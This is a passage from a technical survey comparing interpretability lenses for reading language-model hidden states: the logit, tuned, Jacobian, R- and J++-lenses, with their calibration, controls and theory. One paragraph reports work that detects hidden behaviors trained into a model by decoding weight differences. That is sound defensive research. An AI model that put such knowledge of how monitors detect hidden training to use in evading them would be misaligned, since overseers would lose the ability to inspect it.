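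These output-matching scores work for finding out when a prediction forms, but they are a poor fit for the J-lens. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to compare how models recognize danger, the lens's distribution shows what the model could go on to say and should not be read as a next-token prediction.

### Full-vocabulary and restricted confidence in practice

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, computed both kinds of confidence on the same data. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake. The choices were labeled A and B, with the assignment randomized for each article, and the logit lens read the last prompt token at every layer. Their main score was the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into $M=10$ bins by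 confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

The experiment compared original articles with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in other styles. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised the final-layer error by 0.22 to 0.40 with full-vocabulary confidence and by 0.21 to 0.38 with restricted confidence. The two measures differed by at most about 0.05 on the large effects. For neutral and objective rewrites, the choice of measure could change the sign of the effect. On one dataset, Llama's error fell by 0.016 with full-vocabulary confidence but rose by 0.007 with restricted confidence. Singh and colleagues draw no conclusions from the direction of these effects.

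An absolute gap of 0.05 isn't always small, either. Mistral's error on the original articles in the same dataset was 0.048 with one measure and 0.101 with the other.

This agreement holds at the final layer, where the model is about to output an answer letter. In the middle layers, the top token is often an ordinary word, so full-vocabulary accuracy is near zero until about layer 22 of 32, even though random guessing between A and B would be right half the time. A score that low means the readout is not yet in the form of an answer letter, but the model may already lean toward "real" or "fake".

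### How a readout with no content can score well

GPT-2 and Pythia use a final normalization, LayerNorm, that also adds a learned bias vector $b$ after rescaling. With $w_t$ for token $t$'s row of $W_U$, $m(h)$ for the mean of the coordinates and $s(h)$ for their standard deviation, the token's score is

$$\text{score}_t = w_t \cdot \Big(\gamma \odot \frac{h - m(h)}{s(h)}\Big) + w_t \cdot b.$$

The last term is the same for every text, position and layer. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses it as a statistic for each token, because tokens with strongly negative values tend to have low probabilities.

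In GPT-2, the term $w_t \cdot b$ mostly encodes how common a token is. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between this term and word frequency in GPT-2 small. Removing $b$ raised the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training corpus from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small and to 0.34 in medium, but only to 0.17 in the two larger models. This artifact should therefore be strongest in small GPT-2 models.

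Suppose the bias term is 3 for "the" and 0 for both "Paris" and "Rome". At a late layer on a text about Paris, the part that depends on the state might be 1, 6 and 2. The totals are 4, 6 and 2, so "Paris" ranks first. At a middle layer, the vector lines up less well with the rows of $W_U$, so that part might be only 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The totals are then 3.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and "the" ranks first. On a text about Rome, the same layer might give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and "the" again ranks first. Without the bias, both middle-layer readouts would have ranked the correct city first.

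A readout that returns the same frequent tokens at every position still scores above zero, because models often predict those tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, about a third of final predictions are among the ten most frequent tokens, so a fixed list of those ten would contain the model's top prediction that often without using any information from the hidden state.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMS normalization, which has no bias vector. Their unembedding matrices still encode frequency, as Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, showed by finding a single direction $d$ for which $\text{softmax}(W_U d)$ approximates the token frequencies of a large corpus. They split the normalized final state into $\lambda d$ and a part perpendicular to $d$, which gives

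$$p(t) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(t)^{\lambda}\, L_{\text{context}}(t).$$

The weight on frequency, $\lambda$, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full). On coherent Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the passage went on. In Llama-3.2-1B, it stayed high throughout when the tokens were in random order. In Llama-3.2-3B, it jumped back up when a second article began partway through.

This preference changes with the input, unlike the LayerNorm bias. Liu, Arora and colleagues measured it only at the final state, and its size in intermediate layers is an open question. But any decoded vector with a component along $d$ will favor common tokens. A constant preference can also arise without a bias vector. If the states at a layer have a nonzero average, that average adds the same scores to every readout, apart from rescaling.

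Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens puts more probability on certain tokens than the final output does until the very end of the network, so its errors are in principle predictable. The favored tokens don't have to be frequent ones.

### Frequent and rare tokens in early layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, shows how much the choice of lens can change what a layer appears to contain. They sorted each model's vocabulary into four buckets by frequency in English Wikipedia: the 10 most frequent tokens (23–25% of the text), the next 90, the next 900 and the rest. They then cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the bucket of the top-ranked token at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

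With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens at Pythia's first layer came from the top-ten bucket. About 80% of these guesses changed by the last layer, as did nearly all early guesses from the rarest bucket. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers produce frequent words as statistical guesses, which later layers refine. The plain logit lens instead gave mostly rare tokens at early layers, as described above.

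The Pythia figures also show how often a readout can match the model's output just by guessing common words. If 75% of the first layer's top tokens are very common words and 20% of those match the output, these words alone produce agreement at about 15% of positions. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. An average over ordinary text combines these groups, but splitting agreement by frequency bucket would separate them.

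Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens was creating the pattern by comparing each token's average probability in the readouts with its average in the final output. In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's averages closely matched the final output's, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in the early layers. They also retrained the tuned lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. They argued that a bias from training would appear at every layer, not only the early ones.

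These results don't settle whether the model itself is predicting frequent words. The tuned lens is trained to minimize its average KL divergence from the model's output. When a state contains no usable information, the lens does this by returning the model's average output distribution, whose top token is a very common word. This would also produce matching averages, and the effect would fade in later layers as the states became more informative. The retraining test is harder to explain this way, but if frequent tokens share a direction in $W_U$, training the lens on the other common words could also raise the logit for "the".

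Another check used activation patching, which copies a state from one run of the model into another. Gupta and colleagues copied states from sentiment questions into multiple-choice questions. When they copied states from early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but beyond a certain layer it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top. In Llama-3-8B, the lens ranked them on top only after the change, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, took one of the top places. The results support reading answer options in the middle layers, but the experiment didn't test the frequent words that the lens shows in the first few layers.

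### The right content under another word

A score that accepts only one exact token can also be too strict. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. From the same state at layer 26, a J-lens fitted on English text returned "London" and one fitted on Chinese text returned the Chinese word for London. If the target is "London", the second readout counts as a miss.

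A readout's top token often depends on the language of the text used to fit the lens. On Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese text had different top tokens on 64–100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed on only 1–10%. The language of the top token is therefore poor evidence of the language the model is working in. Refitting a lens on new text is a useful control because it shows how much of a readout comes from the fitting corpus.

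Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, breaks a score into parts that different tokens can share. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of $W_U$, so that each row is an average row $\mu$ plus a few weighted feature directions $d_i$ and a leftover $r_v$. For a vector $\tilde h$ that a lens passes to the unembedding, token $v$'s score is then

$$\tilde h \cdot w_v = \tilde h \cdot \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h \cdot d_i) + \tilde h \cdot r_v.$$

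On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the leftover contributed −0.06. Features about software defects contributed most. When the English and Chinese J-lenses had different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens in 44% of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% on Ministral.

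The decomposition is approximate. Across six models, the features alone gave the right sign and came within half of the true size for 72–81% of score differences. Separately trained dictionaries can also divide the same score differently. Because the features come from $W_U$, they explain why a lens produced a word but don't show whether the model uses it.

### Controls

The easiest control is to pair each concept with a readout from the wrong place, either a shuffled position or an unrelated prompt. If "spider" ranks as well there as it does on the spider question, the layer's readout favors the word regardless of the input. Unrelated prompts give a cleaner comparison than shuffled positions, because attention may have copied the concept to other positions in the same prompt. This control catches errors caused by the LayerNorm bias, outlier coordinates, or a tuned lens that returns the average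 output.

Comparing a readout against a prompt that omits the target word can't rule out that the word appears only because the prompt mentions it. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about something else, such as citrus fruits. When they left out the instruction to think about it, the target word almost never topped the J-lens readout. But mentioning the concept could raise the word nearly as much as telling the model to concentrate on it, so a prompt that only mentions the word is a better baseline than one that omits it.

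Comparison tokens test whether the readout picks out this specific concept. Random tokens make a weak test because nearly any word related to the text will beat them. Words of the same frequency and category, such as other animals for "spider", make a harder one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times, took each concept's best rank over a band of layers and a span of tokens. When a model was asked to bring a concept to mind, the concept scored no better than matched alternatives, with a difference of at most 0.01, and asking or not asking made no difference either. Searching the same layers and tokens for the alternatives also accounts for chance hits from looking in many places. A concept that passes this test is specific to the context, but the model may still not be using it.

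Someone should also read the returned tokens, because exact matching misses synonyms and translations. Counting the distinct top tokens across a varied set of prompts quickly exposes a readout that keeps returning commas and "the". A sensible-looking list is still weak evidence, since people easily find a theme in ten loosely related words.

To find out whether the model uses a concept, one has to edit it and see whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues exchange a concept $s$ for another, $t$, by measuring how much of each J-lens vector is in the state and swapping the two amounts. With $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and $V^{\dagger}$ its pseudoinverse,

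$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "spider" may already contain some "8", in which case the swap would edit the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. The concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model reads the concept first and then computes the answer.

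An edit also needs a control, because any large enough disturbance can change an output. Liu, Arora and colleagues reduced the frequency component of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's final state to 65% of its size, and the model made 14.3% fewer errors on math word problems. Changes of the same size in a random direction only made its performance worse.

A failed edit is harder to interpret because the model may not use the concept, or may use a version stored along a different direction from the one the lens reads. Whether an edit works can also depend on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in four tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but had no effect when it had to continue the passage, which it still did in Spanish.

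## Corrected readouts: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) both multiply the state by a layer-specific matrix before the final normalization and the unembedding. Researchers train the tuned lens to imitate the model's final output, but compute the J-lens from how small changes in a state affect the final layer. The two lenses can therefore return different words for the same state.

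### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023, when the logit lens was giving poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. They made it by changing the logit lens in two steps.

The logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero. The first step is to replace that zero with a learned constant $b_\ell$, which is a better guess if those layers add much the same vector on most texts. The constant can also cancel a layer's fixed bias toward certain tokens. That bias was large in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the KL divergence between the model's average output and the logit lens's average readout was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the KL divergence between the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is only 0.0068 bits.

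The second step adds a matrix $A_\ell$ to undo coordinate drift:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

In the earlier toy model, a middle layer stored "Paris" along the direction for "Rome". The right $A_\ell$ for that layer swaps the two coordinates, turning (0.1, 1) into (1, 0.1).

The model's weights stay fixed during training. An optimizer adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$ between the final output and the readout, averaged over a batch of text. Belrose and colleagues started from the plain logit lens and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens. The target is the model's own prediction, even where it is wrong about the next word, so adding information the model lacks would not lower the loss.

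In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. A perplexity of 20 means that a readout is about as uncertain of the next token as a uniform choice among 20 tokens. In BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens helped whether or not the decoder also ran the model's final layer. Since nostalgebraist's 2021 decoder ran that layer, the tuned lens does something that decoder did not.

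A correction fitted at one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked at neighboring layers, with a modest drop in performance. The drop was larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78 between similarity and drop), as expected if the correction matrix compensates for drift. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On ordinary text, its KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat data the two lenses did not differ significantly.

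All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the correction doesn't always matter in newer work. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can explain closed ones, replaced its logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes/no questions. The results didn't change significantly, although the check used only one training run.

### Reading the state or guessing the answer

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it may skip the model's intermediate steps. In the spider example, the output gives "8" a high probability and "spider" almost none. If a middle layer holds "spider" and "number of legs", the trained matrix can learn to map that state to "8", because such states usually lead to that output, even though the model hasn't computed it yet. Training favors this because the loss penalizes a readout of "spider".

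*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on a prompt about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" ranked below it in some layers. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. On a poetry prompt, where the next token is a line break, the tuned lens shows whitespace.

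Early layers have a different problem. Over roughly the first 33 layers, the tuned lens's directions for each token were nearly the same as the logit lens's, with a cosine of about 0.9. Without $b_\ell$, the two lenses gave almost identical readouts, so the tuned lens's advantage at these depths came from a constant that is the same for every text. One might worry that the frequent words Gupta and colleagues found in early layers also come from such a constant, though they studied other models.

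Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. They identified the directions that most affected the lens's readout. Removing those directions from the model's states tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output, which is good evidence that the lens isn't relying on irrelevant correlations. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the lens could use the "spider" direction to predict "8" while the model uses the same direction to compute it.

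Whether skipping ahead is a fault depends on the question. The tuned lens is the natural choice for estimating how early the final answer becomes predictable from the state, and in Anthropic's tests it matched the model's output best at every depth. The J-lens matched the output worst of the three, with a higher KL divergence than the plain logit lens through most of the network.

### The Jacobian lens

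Gurnee and colleagues published the J-lens in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in coordinate $i$ of the final state per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the intermediate state, for very small changes. The J-lens averages these tables:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{texts},\; t,\; t'\ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

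where $h_L$ is the final state. The readout is the logit lens applied to the corrected state:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The average runs over the position $t$ where the change occurs, the position $t'$ where its effect appears, and a set of ordinary texts. The plain logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction that most raises that token's score on average (before normalization).

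Suppose a later layer in the Paris–Rome model adds $(h_2 - h_1,\; h_1 - h_2)$ to the state $(h_1, h_2)$, turning it into $(h_2, h_1)$. The Jacobian is then the matrix that swaps the coordinates, so the J-lens correctly returns "Paris". If the layer instead adds (0.9, −0.9) to every state, the model still answers "Paris" on this text, but the Jacobian is the identity because the derivative of a constant is zero. The J-lens then returns "Rome", as the logit lens does, whereas a tuned lens could learn the constant.

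The J-lens estimates the next token poorly because it leaves out constants. It also has no learned constant that could make it return the same common words on every text.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix a concept's general effect with its particular use in that prompt. If the prompt asks how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, strengthening the model's representation of "spider" might mostly raise the score of "8". In other texts it would raise the scores of other words, but it would often also make the model more likely to say "spider". Averaging the Jacobian over many texts keeps the effects they have in common.

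Future positions matter because a model often retrieves a fact before using it. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where the next word is "plays". A lens designed to show only the next word is unlikely to show "basketball" there.

The same review explains why slopes might work better than a fitted regression. Regression estimates what the final state will contain when the model represents basketball, including whatever later layers are likely to compute from it. A slope measures the effect of strengthening that representation very slightly, which is too small a change to trigger the further computation. This is a plausible explanation for the "Mars" result, though the network's nonlinearities still affect the slopes.

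### Computing the matrix

Fitting a J-lens uses backpropagation, the procedure that normally calculates gradients for training. For each prompt:

1. Run the model once and save the state at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate of the final state and propagate a gradient of 1 backward from that coordinate at every position. Attention only carries information forward in the text, so the gradient that arrives at position $t$ is the sum of its effects on $t$ and all later positions.
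3. Average the gradients over the positions $t$. This gives one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer at once.
4. Repeat for every other coordinate, then average the finished matrices over prompts.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the reference code sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If the average weights every pair of positions equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalization removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where the states have unusual statistics.

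Fitting the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per coordinate per prompt. For Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 2,560 coordinates, 10 prompts take 25,600 backward passes and Anthropic's default of 1,000 prompts takes 2.56 million. But the prompts are only 128 tokens long, and the passes run in batches. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a lens for a model of about 950 billion parameters, processes 64 of 6,144 coordinates at a time, so each prompt needs 96 batched passes. Nanda's group fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts in about an hour, using eight H200 GPUs. Once the matrix is fitted, each readout requires one extra matrix multiplication.

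### The lenses compared on hidden concepts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The concept was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, and they looked for it at one chosen position. It counted as recovered at $k$ if any layer ranked it in the top $k$. They then combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score. In the version that *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives, it is

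$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\log_{10} 100}\int_{k=1}^{100} \text{pass@}k \;\, d(\log_{10} k),$$

where pass@$k$ is the share of concepts recovered. A concept whose best rank is 1 contributes a full point, one at rank 10 about half a point, and one outside the top 100 nothing.

The J-lens came first and the tuned lens last on all six tasks. The table shows how far the J-lens beat the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. It also includes scores from *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter that ran the same kinds of prompt on the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. Fitting the tutorial's lens on 100 prompts took about 11 hours on a laptop.

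| Task | Hidden concept | J-lens margin, Anthropic | J-lens AUC, Qwen | Logit lens AUC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | the linking fact, such as "Mars" | modest | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Association | an idea that a passage evokes | modest | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Multilingual | an English word behind a foreign-language prompt | substantial | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Order of operations | a partial result in arithmetic | substantial | 0.638 | 0.242 |
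| Poetry | a planned rhyme | substantial | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Typo | the correct spelling | substantial | 0.781 | 0.432 |

The J-lens also scores higher than the logit lens on every task with the small model, but by different margins. Its multihop score is twice the logit lens's, whereas Anthropic found only a modest difference. Neither lens recovers much on poetry. The margin on one model is therefore a poor predictor of the margin on another.

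In Anthropic's results, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, where the next token is a period or a line break and carries no information about the concept. The benchmark favors the J-lens in this respect, since every target differs from the output that the tuned lens learns to predict. But it may also understate the J-lens's advantage because it uses the best layer for each concept. A lens that shows "Mars" only near the end scores the same as one that shows it 20 layers earlier.

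Editing the model's state compares the lenses more fairly, because the result doesn't depend on which words a lens ranks highly. Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the state. On multihop questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In all three Claude models tested, swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer to match the new concept substantially more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions.

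### How much comes from future tokens

Most variations in how Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens changed its benchmark scores little. It already beat the other two lenses with 10 prompts, and going up to 1,000 brought modest gains. Nanda interprets the same results as showing that even a single prompt gives a respectable lens. Taking the median of the matrices instead of the mean, or leaving out positions before punctuation, brought no meaningful improvement.

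Stopping at the second-to-last layer helped slightly, and Gurnee and colleagues made this the default for Sonnet 4.5. Including the final layer sometimes added noisy words to the readout, perhaps because that layer mostly adjusts the next-token probabilities.

Another variation computed the Jacobian with the attention pattern frozen. Changing a state can affect both what later positions receive from it and which positions they attend to, and freezing the pattern leaves only the first effect in the Jacobian. Readout scores stayed about the same, so changes in where the model attends are not what makes the concepts readable. Removing the resulting directions sometimes had a larger effect on the output.

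The most informative variation kept only the effect on the present position, $t' = t$. Nanda concludes from these scores that the present-only lens is only mildly better than the logit lens, and that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from counting future tokens. If so, much of the improvement comes from predicting what the model might output at any later point instead of what it will output next, and correcting for drift explains less of it than the usual description of the J-lens suggests.

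However, when Gurnee and colleagues themselves inspected readouts from earlier layers, they found the present-only lens noticeably better than the logit lens. The best-layer score could easily hide this difference, because the concept is often still present in later layers, where the logit lens works well.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, using 200 texts to fit each lens. They counted the cells in the readout grid where the hidden concept was in the top ten:

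| Task | Full J-lens | Present position only | Future positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 |
| Association | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Multilingual | 40.07 | 33.61 | 30.44 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 18.84 | 16.91 |
| Typo | 14.40 | 16.11 | 10.78 |
| Average | 18.71 | 17.07 | 15.02 |

Present-only Jacobians keep about 91% of the full lens's average, so future tokens look much less important here. They matter most on multihop questions, where the future-only lens does as well as the full one, but on arithmetic it finds only half as many cells as the full lens. Yan and colleagues didn't include the logit lens in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens remains without future tokens. Nanda's conclusion may hold for Claude and for some tasks, but it isn't yet a general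 explanation.

Averaging over all pairs of positions may also be wasteful. Yan and colleagues measured the size of each pair's Jacobian and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Keeping only the largest 20% raised the average count from 18.71 to 22.14, but keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.45.

### Why early layers remain hard to read

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readouts are about as noisy as logit-lens readouts. One explanation is that a single matrix can't approximate dozens of nonlinear layers well. Yan and colleagues make this explanation precise by comparing the average Jacobian with the best possible linear approximation.

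Let $f(h)$ be the average final state, over the present and later positions, that follows from an intermediate state $h$. The line that best predicts $f(h)$ in the least-squares sense has slope

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The J-lens uses the average slope of $f$ instead. In one dimension, if $h$ has probability density $p$, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,(\log p)'(h)\big],$$

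provided that $f(h)p(h)$ vanishes at both ends. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $(\log p)'(h) = -(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$. The right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)/\sigma^2$, which is the least-squares slope. The same argument works for vectors, so with Gaussian states the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ exactly. Statisticians know this result as Stein's lemma.

Curvature limits how well any linear lens can work. Non-Gaussian states can also make the average Jacobian a poor lens even when a good linear lens exists. The function $f(h) = h^3$ shows both problems. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3, but the best line still leaves 40% of the variance unexplained because the function is curved. If $h$ is almost always close to 1 or −1, a line of slope 1 predicts $h^3$ nearly perfectly, but the average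 slope is still about 3 because the curve is steep at those two points.

Yan and colleagues found that on Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, and so does the total error they measured. This is consistent with the noisy readouts from early layers. Their formula for the total is less convincing, because it adds an error in the predicted state to a difference between two matrices. The second term would have to account for how much the states vary in each direction to be in the same units as the first.

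In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian assumption because outlier features and massive activations make real states far from Gaussian. If the assumption held, the J-lens would also be a kind of regression, and Nanda's contrast between slopes and regression would largely disappear.

Gurnee and colleagues' *template lens* offers some indirect evidence on this point. To make a vector for a word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before it, averaged the model's states at those points, subtracted the average for other words and multiplied by the inverse covariance. If the states were Gaussian, this vector would roughly equal the J-lens vector, by Stein's lemma. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This suggests that the states' departure from a Gaussian distribution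 affects which words appear, though the comparison is inexact because the template lens targets a word's probability and the J-lens targets the final state.

Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions survive the averaging. Take a direction $v$ of length 1 and write $K$ for the Jacobian between one pair of positions in one context. The size of the average response is then

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

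The magnitude $a$ is the average size of $Kv$. The *lag coherence* $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction of that size that remains after averaging over later positions, and the *context coherence* $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the remainder that is left after averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. If a change raises "Paris" at one position and lowers it equally at the next, the effects cancel and $\rho_\tau$ is 0. If another change has an effect of (1, 0) in half of all contexts and (0, 1) in the other half, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so $\rho_c$ is 0.71.

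This equation holds however the states are distributed. It implies that the J-lens favors directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token and similar across texts. A document's topic probably meets these conditions, but a word's part of speech changes too quickly. The equation also explains how the J-lens can show content that makes up little of a state's variance, since variance doesn't appear in it.

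To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the strongest J-lens directions matched them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in how fast they cycled, the order was right in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The results were noisier when the variables differed in how much their effects depended on context. The transformer's $\rho_c$ stayed well above the theoretical value even for the variable whose effects should have canceled completely.

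The theory suggests why the J-lens fails at early layers, although the toy models don't test this explanation. An early state passes through more layers before the output, so its effects have more chances to differ between contexts and cancel in the average. This would fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early J-lens vectors are confined to a small part of the residual stream. If few directions remain after averaging, thousands of tokens have to share them, and the lens can't separate the tokens well.

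The two analyses are compatible apart from the Gaussian assumption. Yan and colleagues study how accurately one matrix can replace the later layers, and Ostrow and colleagues what kind of content passes through that matrix. But Ostrow and colleagues' formula covers only later positions, and Yan and colleagues found especially large Jacobians at the current position, particularly in later layers.

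### The R-lens and other ways of estimating the matrix

A better estimate of $J_\ell$ won't improve early-layer readouts if those layers contain nothing readable. The R-lens tests this by changing only how gradients propagate backward. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lens files for eight open models, pairs each R-lens with a J-lens fitted on the same 25 texts. Both use the same forward computation, so any difference in their readouts is due to the gradients.

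The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For standard dense models there are three:

- The normalization's divisor counts as a constant. With an ordinary gradient, making a vector longer has no effect on its normalized value, so the slope in the vector's own direction is zero.
- The activation function SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats that factor as a constant too, so the slope is just $\sigma(x)$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives exactly the function's output.
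- Where the network multiplies two branches $g$ and $u$, the R-lens halves the gradient. The ordinary slopes credit each branch with the whole product $gu$, which counts it twice.

With these rules, the gradient describes how much each part of the state contributed to the result instead of how the result would respond to a tiny change. The R-lens therefore lacks the direct causal meaning of the J-lens matrix, and showing that its directions affect the model's computation requires separate evidence.

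The R-lens developers claim that it gives cleaner readouts in early layers than the J-lens. For "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they report that "basketball" appears at the token "Jordan" at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. They also removed each lens's direction for the hidden concept on 30 multihop questions, and removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy the most in nearly all the models.

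If these results hold up, some early content is present and linearly readable, but the J-lens misses it because of how it estimates the matrix. Curvature would then not be the whole explanation. The comparison is less fair for two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, because the developers tried several versions of the R-lens on them and kept the one that gave the best readouts. The R-lens had its largest advantage over the J-lens on one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The dense models are a better test because the same three rules apply throughout.

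The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, uses the same kind of backward pass but averages differently. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and adds these up with positive or negative weights. The weights are fitted so that the lens finds known intermediate concepts in a set of practice questions. A good score on similar questions is therefore weaker evidence for the J++-lens than for the J-lens, which needs no labeled answers.

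Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lenses on an unrelated problem, finding hidden behaviors that someone had trained into Qwen3.5-4B. They compared the altered model's weights with the original's, extracted the main directions of change at each layer and decoded them as words. The J++-lens ranked a word naming the hidden behavior higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and placed it in the top ten in 11. The ordinary J-lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 settings, but it seldom improved the word's rank when all layers were combined, because it raised the same unrelated words at many layers. When they decoded differences between the two models' states instead of their weights, neither lens consistently beat the logit lens.

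## Finding the readable band from the model's own structure

Choosing a band because it shows the expected words is circular. One way to avoid this is to choose the band beforehand, using measurements that involve no target word.

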